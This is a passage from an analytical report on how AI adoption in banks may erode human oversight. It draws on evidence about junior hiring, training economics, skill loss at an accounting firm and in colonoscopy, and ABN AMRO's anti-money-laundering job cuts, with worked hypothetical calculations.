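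Timothy Lee, who leads Warwick University's business and finance society, told Bloomberg that class sizes had grown a lot before the pandemic and that banks no longer needed so many people. Some of the reduction may therefore be an ordinary response to weaker business. The two-thirds figure is best treated as an upper limit for some banks and an assumption worth testing in a model.

### Young workers in the wider economy

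Better data exist for the American economy as a whole. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, then compares employment by age since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

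Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

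The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people into the most exposed jobs, as the rate at which young people left those jobs did not rise. Declines were larger where people mostly used AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they used it as an aid. Both findings fit the concern about future overseers, since a firm can stop recruiting without announcing any redundancies.

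Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the least exposed fifth. They describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the gap and made it statistically weak. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their 30-point relative fall since mid-2020 only reversed that boom.

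The most serious weakness is that the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a difference of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, and possibly zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The ADP sample has too many large firms to represent the whole economy. Big banks are large firms, so the ADP figures may describe them better than the survey does, but nobody has shown this.

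Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, offer remote work as a different explanation. Juniors need supervision and feedback, which are harder to give from a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has a reason to prefer experienced recruits. The jobs that people can do at home are largely the same jobs that AI can help with (the two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77), so a study that looks only at AI could easily attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

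To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler collected 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. High exposure to either AI or remote work, considered alone, predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

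When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same remote-work measure to their payroll data, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations fell only from 18 points to 15. They think the two studies disagree because Lambert and Schindler use different data, from online CVs and job advertisements. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI, and their data stop in 2025.

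Timing also counts against AI as the original cause. The junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers since early 2021, and that only 3.7% of American firms said they used AI in September 2023. EPI's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. None of this explains why the payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026, when the pandemic boom was long over and interest rates had come down from their peak.

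Firms that spend heavily on AI don't seem to have stopped hiring juniors either. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp, a financial software company, and Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. As with Evident's comparison of banks, though, growing firms may be able to afford both AI and more junior staff.

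AI is probably one of several causes of weak junior hiring, and its share may be growing. A bank that hires fewer juniors because of remote work also ends up with fewer future reviewers, and those it does hire may learn more slowly. That problem would be easier to fix, though, since Lambert and Schindler believe managers can learn to train people at a distance.

Evidence specific to finance is thin. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, cites research by Eisfeldt and Schubert that found finance occupations almost twice as exposed to generative AI as the average occupation. But exposure means only that AI could change the work, and Sisodia warns against reading the payroll results as a forecast for investment banking. Using financial analysts as an example, Lambert and Schindler estimate that by 2025 about 1 in 20 new analyst hires had shifted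 from a junior to a senior person, relative to hiring of carpenters. They derived this figure from their general estimate for remote work, not from a count of hires at banks.

### Why firms may train too few people

Economists have long doubted that a bank can be counted on to train the reviewers it knows it will need in ten years, because training in general skills benefits whichever firm employs the person afterwards. Gary Becker identified this problem. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano applies it to banks, arguing that Goldman Sachs has little reason to spend millions on training analysts if JPMorgan can then hire them away.

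Firms have traditionally recovered the cost of training juniors through the useful work they do. An analyst works long hours building models and checking documents, and the bank earns enough in fees from that work to recover its costs before she can leave. If AI does the same work almost for free, she has much less to offer in exchange for training.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. They assume that the junior can't pay for training in cash or make a binding promise to pay later. AI then has two opposing effects. It raises the floor, the skill level below which a junior's work has no value, and it can raise the ceiling, the amount a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. Training is certain to remain at least as profitable as it was before AI if the ceiling is more than *e* (about 2.72) times the floor.

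A stripped-down version shows where *e* comes from. Let a fully trained person produce 1 unit a year, let the interest rate be *r*, and let training last *T* years, during which the junior's only pay is what she learns. She can leave at any time and earn what her knowledge is worth. The firm therefore has to release its knowledge gradually and keep the last of it until the end. If it does this so that staying is always just worth her while, her discounted output during training adds up to

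value of training to the firm = *T* × *e*^(−*rT*).

This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. At that length, the junior can at first produce 1/*e*, or about 37%, of what an expert produces.

An AI system that can produce less than 37% of an expert's output on its own does not affect training, because the firm would have started its juniors above that level anyway. A more capable system forces the firm to start juniors at a higher level, which leaves it less knowledge to trade for their work. At an interest rate of 10%, training without AI lasts ten years and is worth about 3.7 years of an expert's output to the firm. If AI can produce 60% of an expert's output, training lasts about five years and is worth 3.1 years of output. At 90%, it lasts about one year and is worth 0.9. The firm stops training people once that value no longer covers the cost of recruiting and teaching them.

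The result depends on whether AI improves experts as fast as it replaces beginners. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), an account of the research, also mentions ways to help juniors pay for training. They could accept lower pay for some years afterwards, or governments could offer grants and loans. Universities could also teach them enough to be more useful than AI from the start.

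Banks fit the model only loosely. Junior bankers earn salaries, although some work 100 hours a week or more. A bank also continues to benefit from training after it ends if the person stays. Knowledge of a bank's own systems is worth less to a rival, so that part of the training is safer to pay for. Banks may therefore have stronger reasons to train overseers than they do in the model. But to work out where it stands relative to *e*, a bank would need to know what its AI produces without people, and few are likely to have measured this.

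Ide's conclusion is gloomier, because in his model the loss can occur even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. Each expert needs several juniors, and each junior ends up as skilled as the expert she worked for. Every junior wants to learn from the best experts, but wages can't fall below zero, so places with those experts are scarce. When AI takes over some routine tasks, the best experts need fewer juniors. The displaced juniors go to weaker experts instead, learn less, and later become weaker teachers.

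If a leading banker needed six analysts per deal and AI reduces this to four, two people who would have learned from her now learn from someone else. Output rises at once because the AI is more productive at those tasks, but the spread of good practice slows over many years. Graduates who once joined the top firms might go to smaller ones instead, which would not show up in a count of junior jobs. Ide mentions anecdotal reports of such moves.

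Ide's result could reverse if AI saved the leading banker enough time to run two deals at once, because she would then train eight analysts instead of six. New kinds of work that need juniors could also reverse it. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but that evidence comes largely from the same research on young workers that Lambert and Schindler dispute.

### An illustration with 1,000 reviewers

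A simple calculation shows how slowly a shortage could appear. The numbers are invented for the purpose and describe no actual bank. Let *q* be the share of reviewers who leave each year, *p* the share of juniors who eventually become reviewers, and *k* the number of years this takes. Then

reviewers next year = (1 − *q*) × reviewers now + *p* × juniors hired *k* years ago.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 reviewers and hires 400 juniors a year. If *q* is 10%, *p* is 25% and *k* is 8, it loses 100 reviewers a year and gains 100, so the number holds steady. If the bank then cuts its junior intake by two-thirds, to about 133, it will gain only 33 reviewers a year after the delay.

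| Years after the cut | Reviewers if hiring stays at 133 | Reviewers if the bank returns to 400 hires in year 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 933 | 933 |
| 13 | 727 | 727 |
| 21 | 503 | 503 |
| 30 | 399 | 807 |

For eight years the bank saves money and loses no reviewers. By year 13, 727 remain, and if nothing changes the number falls towards 333. The right-hand column shows what happens if the bank reacts in year 13. It keeps losing reviewers for another eight years, because the small classes it has already hired are still working their way up. It doesn't get back to 727 until year 27, by which time the executives who made the original cut would probably have retired.

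### When fewer juniors would not mean a shortage

In the long run the number of reviewers settles at *p* × juniors hired each year ÷ *q*, so the bank could offset smaller classes by keeping more of each class. To hold 1,000 reviewers with 133 hires a year, it would need 75% of juniors to become reviewers instead of 25%. Some increase is plausible. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, summarises research on firms that adopted AI, where junior hiring slowed but promotions of existing staff rose. Tripling the rate would be hard, though, and the bank would have to promote some people it would previously have passed over.

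AI might also reduce the number of reviewers a bank needs. If each person could use it to review three times as much work to the same standard, 333 reviewers could do what 1,000 did before. But AI also makes drafts easier to produce, so a bank may produce more of them. If the volume of work doubled, a bank that had cut its reviewers to 333 would need 667.

If juniors became reviewers in four years instead of eight, several classes would qualify at about the same time and the bank could correct mistakes sooner. The long-run number of reviewers would still be 333, because *k* doesn't appear in the formula for it. To raise that number, training would have to produce more reviewers from each class, not just produce them earlier.

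*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that AI will create realistic, personalised simulations that teach far more efficiently than ordinary work. If so, juniors might need fewer live deals to become competent, but they or their employers would have to pay for practice that used to earn money. And as Bainbridge noted, nobody can simulate an unforeseen problem. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes instead that firms give juniors a share of the work that AI doesn't yet cover, to do unaided. The firm would accept somewhat worse work now in return for more capable staff later.

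Finally, the bank could hire reviewers from outside. In the illustration it would need about 67 a year, which one large bank could manage while its rivals keep training people. If most banks cut their junior classes together, they would compete for the same shrinking group of experienced staff, and higher pay would mainly move those people between banks.

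## An accounting firm that lost a skill to its software, and experiments on the same effect

A bank with plenty of reviewers can still lose the ability to check its AI if those reviewers stop doing the work themselves. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), one of the fullest accounts of this loss in an office, describes an accounting firm in Northern Europe whose accountants handed one task to software for seven years. When the firm took the software away, they found they could no longer do the task.

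The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books of other companies. The task was fixed-asset accounting, which covers things a company owns for years, such as buildings, machines and cars. A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years as depreciation. In the firm's country, the depreciation in a company's accounts may differ from that on its tax return, and the accountant must track the difference.

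Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. It deducts €10,000 a year in its accounts, but on its tax return it deducts 25% of the remaining value each year. The tax deduction is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second, so after two years the company has deducted €23,750 more on its tax returns than in its accounts. If nobody records that difference, the balance sheet stops matching the tax forms, and years later it is hard to find where the mismatch began.

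### Seven years with the software

Until 2008 the accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program that calculated the depreciation and produced the tax forms. The supplier updated the program when the law changed, and the accountants only had to enter the price of each asset and choose a depreciation method. Questions from the tax office, which had been routine, almost stopped.

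The firm took precautions. The program could explain its calculations, and the supplier offered training. Managers appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the rest of the team. But the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One, whom the researchers call Amy, recalled tuning out during the internal training. Another, Mary, copied the program's suggested answers when the tax office asked about something unclear. Both were legally responsible for clients' records.

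In 2015 managers decided to move everything onto one accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, and the managers didn't realise how much the old program had been doing. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old program had always done that automatically. Amy said the team hadn't known that this was "something that should be done". The firm had to call in consultants from the old program's supplier to trace the errors, and one accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

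### How the loss fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge called "shifting the burden". A quick fix relieves a problem but weakens the slower remedy. For example, a tired person drinks coffee instead of sleeping properly and comes to need more coffee.

Accountants can become good at difficult work by doing it attentively, which means following each step, keeping up with the law and checking the result. Software is a quicker fix, but the more the firm's accountants relied on it, the more complacent they became and the less they did of all three. Their skill declined, which would have made the work harder to do by hand and given them another reason to rely on the software.

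Managers went through a similar circle. The software made the department more productive, so they saw no need to insist on training. They encouraged but didn't require the other accountants to attend outside courses, and they never tested anyone's skill. This gave the accountants even less reason to pay attention.

Nobody noticed because everything the firm could easily see was getting better. Errors fell and the accountants had time for other work. The problem would have shown only if someone had asked them to do the task without the program, and there seemed to be no reason to. The head of the department, who knew fixed assets well, later asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from and was surprised to hear that they came from the program's report.

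The explanation is plausible, but it rests on 25 interviews with 16 people, all held after the firm had decided to drop the program. Only four of the employees had experienced the loss themselves, and nobody had measured their skill before or after. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), covers the same firm, so it isn't a second case. According to a later summary by Rinta-Kahila (2024), the firm's accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and believed complacency had caught his team off guard.

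The case also combines three effects that a bank would need to treat differently. An accountant called Sue, who joined the firm before the program arrived, lost a skill. Amy and Mary started in the department at about the same time as the program and never learned the harder parts of the task as well as Sue had. All three paid less attention to the program's output, which can happen even to a person whose skill is intact.

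### How the firm recovered

The accountants began by opening old client records in the program and working out how it had calculated the figures. They read its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent staff on Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. It had the accountants write manuals, and told team leaders to stop giving out answers and to help only when the team couldn't solve a problem itself.

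By mid-2017, about two years after the firm decided to drop the program, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The accountants had asked for automation in the new system, but managers at first refused because they thought people should have the skill. Later the firm tried to automate some of the repetitive parts again.

The firm managed this with most of its experienced people still there. Sue, her team leader and the head of department had all done the work by hand. Even so, the key user's departure alone had been a critical loss. A bank that had cut its older staff after automating would have fewer people to relearn from, and would probably take longer to recover.

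### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine has better measurements of what happens when experts work with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

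Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

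| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, while using AI on other days | Unaided, after AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The rates can be compared within each row but not between countries, because the two studies counted different things. AI clearly helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. Their later unaided rate also looks better than their first one, but the improvement almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

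Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The harm may therefore wear off once doctors stop using the tool, which would suggest that the Polish doctors were paying less attention and had not lost a skill. Three months is also a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that reliance on AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they do not come from rival groups.

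The Polish result may also have little to do with AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took on more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The rate fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, so part of the fall could be a return towards the average. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and called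 it an early signal.

The Norwegian trial has a different weakness, its small size. By the standard formula, a study needs about 1,370 examinations in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. The 13 doctors together did more than that, but neither group did so alone, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer in the last period. For the experienced doctors, the results make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, perhaps because they disliked and ignored the tool. Someone who ignores a tool keeps practising without it, so the trial is weaker evidence about experts who rely on one.

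Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and the doctors who were already best at finding adenomas improved faster. However, doctors may improve over three years even without AI.

### Reviewers who expect help

Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that support the idea that people look less carefully when AI is helping them. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI marked polyps for them. In the other, doctors reading breast scans detected significantly less when they expected AI support.

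A bank analyst may do the same if she knows that software will also check a payment. Testing her with the software off probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because she would know she was the only check and would concentrate. Planting errors in her ordinary work would be a better test. On its own, though, it couldn't show whether she missed the errors through inattention or because she no longer knows what to look for, so a bank would need both tests.

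### Novices who never learn the task

*Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), a paper on mentoring and generative AI, cites two studies of how people learn with AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied high-school mathematics and concluded that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning. A guardrail might be a tutor program that gives hints but not the answer. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how AI affects the skills programmers develop while learning a new library (a collection of ready-made code).

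According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better with AI but do no better, or do worse, once they lose access to it. The outcome depends a good deal on the tool's design. The paper argues that nobody can tell whether AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, because experiments measure learning only in small groups and companies' records of AI use don't measure it at all. Likewise, a bank's system can count the alerts that a junior closed with AI, but not how many she could have resolved alone.

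Software developers describe something similar. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior developers, most participants said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading, research and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked how to write a piece of code because the AI told them. They still asked senior staff about business rules, project conventions and the overall design. Training could suffer, because a senior colleague who hears fewer basic questions has fewer chances to notice what a junior doesn't understand. But it could also benefit from conversations that focus on the firm's own systems and rules, since knowledge of these is what banks find hardest to hire for. The interviews can't settle which effect is larger, because people are poor judges of how much they have learned.

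The best evidence that AI helps beginners comes from a large field study of customer service, cited by Sisodia. An AI assistant raised productivity, far more for novices than for experienced workers. The researchers thought the assistant was partly passing on the habits of the best staff. If so, AI could teach bank juniors how good analysts work. But higher output with the tool doesn't by itself show that the novices could manage without it.

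### Which results apply to banks

The accounting firm is the closest match. Its staff did office work under detailed rules, they stayed responsible for the result, and their mistakes went unnoticed for months. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also review older studies suggesting that heavy reliance on decision software can erode the skills of even highly experienced auditors. Such reliance tends to develop when the task is complex, the user knows the software well and the software suits the way the user thinks. A good fraud or credit tool would meet all these conditions. However, few of the studies measured how much skill people lost, and many predate generative AI.

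Unlike most bank AI, the firm's program almost never made a mistake, so the harm came only when managers removed it. A credit or fraud model regularly gets some cases wrong even when it is working as intended, so inattentive overseers would do damage while it is running. They would also have more chances to learn, provided the bank tells them which of their decisions turned out to be wrong.

Colonoscopy is a weaker match. The doctor has to spot something on a moving picture, which is closer to watching payments as they go through than to reading a loan file, which a loan officer can go back over. But the Polish doctors found an adenoma in about one examination in four. An analyst whose alerts are nearly all false gets much less practice with real cases and has more reason to assume that the next alert is false too.

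### Practice without the tool

Regular work by hand, which Bainbridge recommended, may not be enough to preserve a skill. In the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half of the examinations without AI after it was introduced (648 of 1,382), yet they found less in those examinations than before. If AI was the cause, frequent practice without it did not protect their skill. Practice might work better if someone checked the unaided work and told people what they had missed, but neither colonoscopy study tested this.

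The accounting firm's recovery suggests making training compulsory and spreading knowledge across a team, since relying on a single expert had made the firm vulnerable. The firm made several changes at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also suggest that employers include skills in performance reviews. Because skill is hard to measure directly, they propose watching whether people know what the software is doing, check its output and keep up with the rules. A bank manager could start by asking staff where a figure came from, as the head of department did.

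Budzyń and colleagues recommend studying both AI that explains its answers and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer. For example, a bank could require a loan officer to write down her own view before she sees the score. Explanations alone seem less promising, because the accounting program had them and the accountants hardly used them.

A bank needs a lot of data to tell whether any remedy works. Suppose overseers catch 80% of planted errors and the bank wants to detect a later fall to 70%. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 290 planted errors before and 290 after. If it planted one each working day, each measurement would take more than a year. Detecting a fall to 60% would take only about 80 errors in each period. Small teams will therefore notice a serious loss of skill but may miss a gradual one unless the bank combines their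 results.

### Skills that a bank can let go

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that losing a skill does no harm when technology has made it obsolete, as automatic gearboxes did with changing gear by hand. Practising such a skill takes time away from learning something more useful. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, respondents reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them less deeply, since they began using AI. They also felt they were getting better at designing software and directing AI agents, which may be a good exchange.

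It is hard to know in advance which skills are obsolete. The engineers also spent less time breaking problems into smaller parts, and the survey's researchers say they don't know whether that skill matters for directing AI. At the accounting firm, accounting for fixed assets by hand looked obsolete for seven years, until managers changed the IT system for unrelated reasons.

The accountants could probably have forgotten the arithmetic without much harm, because a spreadsheet does it well. But they needed to remember that the depreciation differences existed and that someone had to record them. Similarly, a bank's staff may not need to calculate a credit score by hand, but some of them should know which checks the score replaced and why the bank used to make them.

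Before letting its staff lose a skill, a bank could ask whether an employee still has to answer for the result, and whether it might ever need to switch the system off or change supplier. If the answer to either is yes, some of its staff should keep the skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that a firm that can no longer do the work itself is in a weaker position to negotiate with the software's supplier.

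## Anti-money-laundering departments at ABN AMRO and TD Bank

Almost all the work in an anti-money-laundering department is checking, so a bank that cuts jobs there is directly cutting overseers. Dutch banks employ about 13,000 people full time in these departments, roughly a fifth of their workforce, at a cost of €1.4 billion a year. They expect to cut around 2,600 of those jobs within two years as AI takes over routine work, according to DutchNews.nl's *Banks expect to cut 2,600 money laundering check jobs* (2025).

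ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks, has started making such cuts. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, held down spending on anti-money-laundering work for about a decade, for reasons unrelated to AI. It pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in 2024.

### How a bank looks for laundered money

The work starts with know-your-customer checks, which also cover what a customer intends to do with the account, according to the Dutch central bank, DNB (2026). Staff then give each customer a risk rating. ABN AMRO's ratings are neutral, medium, increased and unacceptable, and the bank ends its relationship with customers it rates unacceptable.

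Software then checks transactions against scenarios, which are rules describing suspicious patterns, such as large cash deposits followed immediately by transfers abroad. A match produces an alert. An analyst reviews the payments, the customer's file and past behaviour, asks the customer for an explanation if necessary, and closes or escalates the alert. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank reports it to a government unit, which is FIU-NL in the Netherlands and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in the United States.

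AI can help at each stage. In customer checks, financial institutions have told the FSB that it improves accuracy and speed. ABN AMRO's *How AI helps us create long-term value* mentions a tool, GAIVA, that summarises conversations with clients for the analysts. Some other systems rank alerts so that analysts start with the most suspicious, and others close alerts that look harmless. Ranking seems safer as long as analysts get through the whole list, because a person then checks every alert. If they don't, the AI has in effect closed the alerts they never reach.

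Banks have good reason to want this help, because most alerts are false. A consultant told TD Bank in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff couldn't focus on high-risk customers. HSBC has said that a monitoring system it developed with Google finds two to four times as much financial crime as its old one, with 60% fewer false alarms. The figures are the bank's own, and they don't show how much crime the new system misses, which is harder to find out.

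### A worked example with 100,000 alerts

Suppose a bank's software produces 100,000 alerts a year, of which 2,000 are truly suspicious. (All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.) The bank lets an AI system close 80,000 of them and sends the other 20,000 to its analysts. The AI is wrong about 0.5% of the alerts it closes, so

missed cases = 80,000 × 0.005 = 400.

A manager could truthfully report that 99.5% of the AI's closures were correct even though the bank had missed a fifth of its suspicious cases. The percentage is a poor measure here because so few alerts are suspicious. Closing all 100,000 alerts would be correct 98% of the time but miss every suspicious case.

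The analysts are better off, since 8% of the alerts they see are now suspicious instead of 2%. Whether the bank catches more overall depends on how good they were before. Let *b* be the share of suspicious cases they recognised when they reviewed everything, and *a* the share they recognise now. The bank does at least as well with the AI if

1,600 × *a* ≥ 2,000 × *b*, which means *a* ≥ 1.25 × *b*.

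To make up the loss, overworked analysts who used to recognise 60% of suspicious cases would have to recognise 75%, which a smaller caseload might well allow. If they already recognised more than 80%, they couldn't make up the loss however much they improved.

Job cuts use up the time that the AI saves. If the bank removes 80% of the alerts and keeps all its analysts, they have five times as long for each remaining alert. If it also cuts 80% of the analysts, those who remain have no more time per alert than before.

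The bank can find out what the AI misses by having skilled investigators reopen a random sample of closed alerts. The table compares investigators who recognise every suspicious case with those who recognise 60%.

| Closed alerts reopened | Cases found, on average, by investigators who recognise all | Chance they find none | Cases found, on average, by investigators who recognise 60% | Chance they find none |
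|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 37% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 600 | 3 | 5% | 1.8 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5 | under 1% | 3 | 5% |
| 4,000 | 20 | practically zero | 12 | practically zero |

A sample of 200 could easily include none of the 400 missed cases, giving the bank false confidence. A sample of 1,000 would include only about five, but its main use is to estimate the total. Finding five would give an estimate of 400 in 80,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 130 to 930. Reopening 4,000 alerts would narrow the range to roughly 245 to 615. At half an hour each, this would take 2,000 hours, compared with the 40,000 hours the AI saves by closing 80,000.

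As investigators lose skill, the bank finds fewer of the AI's mistakes, so the AI appears to get better. Investigators who recognise only 60% of suspicious cases would find three of the five in a sample of 1,000, and the bank would conclude that the AI misses 240 cases a year when it misses 400.

Investigators can find more missed cases by concentrating on the closed alerts with the highest risk scores. If half of the missed cases were among the 8,000 highest-scoring closed alerts, investigators would find about 25 by reopening 1,000 of them. The bank would still need random checks to find cases that the AI had given low risk scores.

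If a launderer triggers several alerts, an AI with a miss rate of one in five may still miss them all. A fixed model's errors are consistent, which makes them easier to correct but also means that it may close three alerts for the same reason. If its mistakes were independent of each other, it would miss all three only 0.8% of the time.

### ABN AMRO's cuts

ABN AMRO built up its anti-money-laundering work under pressure from the authorities, and in 2021 it agreed to pay €480 million to settle a Dutch criminal investigation into its controls. Other Dutch banks also faced expensive legal cases, and the sector hired heavily to clear backlogs of checks. In October 2025 executives from ABN AMRO and three other banks told a conference that the backlogs were gone and the hiring drive was over, according to DutchNews.nl.

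The next month ABN AMRO announced that it would cut a net 5,200 full-time posts between 2024 and 2028. Business Recorder's *Dutch bank ABN Amro to cut 5,200 jobs by 2028* (2025) put this at more than a fifth of its workforce. The bank expects about half of the reduction to come from people leaving voluntarily. Its announcement mentioned AI only as one of several ways to simplify operations, along with having fewer legal entities, digitising processes and retiring old systems.

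It is unclear how many of these posts are in the anti-money-laundering division. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the bank wanted to replace 35% of the division's staff with AI. An earlier account in Caribbean Focus, relaying the newspaper AD, applied the 35% to customer service, operations and money-laundering checks together. If the earlier account is right, the division could lose much more or less than 35% of its staff. The chief executive, Marguerite Bérard, named the division as one of the units that would lose jobs.

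The bank had already cut more than 1,000 posts in 2025 when it announced the plan, and cut another 528 in the first three months of 2026, according to ABN AMRO (2026). By the end of March it had made about 40% of the planned reduction, or roughly 2,100 posts, and it expected to cut jobs more slowly for the rest of the year. These figures cover the whole bank.

Jaap van der Molen, ABN AMRO's head of financial crime, has argued for change. He called the current approach a "negative business case" because the Dutch authorities seized about €400 million of criminal assets in 2024, while banks spent €1.4 billion on checks. Companies and individuals spent an estimated €1 billion more on the paperwork. The comparison leaves out the crime that the checks deter, which is hard to count, but it suggests that much of the work achieves little. The checks also harm innocent people, because banks have refused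 accounts to some customers, particularly in trades that rely on cash, and to private individuals with foreign backgrounds.

Van der Molen thinks AI could scan transactions alongside company records, leaving analysts only to verify the results. "On paper you could build an entire case file with AI," he said. Eelco Heinen, then the outgoing finance minister, also thought the system had gone too far and wanted banks to focus on high-risk cases, with stronger support from supervisors such as DNB.

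### What the Dutch central bank found in five files

DNB wants banks to take a risk-based approach, matching the depth of each check to the customer's risk. A bank can then check ordinary customers less thoroughly, but it must check risky ones more thoroughly. In July 2026 DNB fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million for failing to do so between September 2023 and September 2024. ABN AMRO accepted the findings and said it had since taken further steps to strengthen its checks.

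DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan ABN AMRO Bank* (2026), the decision imposing the fine, illustrates the failings with five customer files. In most of them, the bank noticed the warning signs and investigated, but staff then made mistakes in deciding whether an explanation was good enough.

One customer belonged to a wealthy family and used his account only to receive large sums and pass them on. Staff at first considered rating him unacceptable, but the bank lowered the rating to medium after a person connected to him said, without sending any documents, that the money came from the sale of a family business. Another customer sold second-hand printing machinery. After the sanctions against Russia, his company stopped trading with Russia and traded more with countries used to get around the sanctions. The bank largely accepted his explanation of where the machines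 went.

The bank was also slow to act. A man who had lived mainly on benefits was receiving large sums from his own new company and withdrawing them in cash, often immediately. He took out about €300,000 before the bank began to investigate and nearly €200,000 more during the investigation. After the bank decided that the risk was unacceptable, he kept withdrawing cash for at least another three weeks, taking out a further €70,000.

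The five cases show that a well-staffed department can do poor work, but not how often ABN AMRO's analysts make mistakes, because DNB chose high-risk files. The failures happened before the bank announced its 5,200 job cuts and while the sector still employed the people it had hired to clear the backlogs. Of the four shortages described earlier, the bank seems to have suffered less from a lack of staff than from a lack of skill or time, and possibly of the authority to stop a customer's payments.

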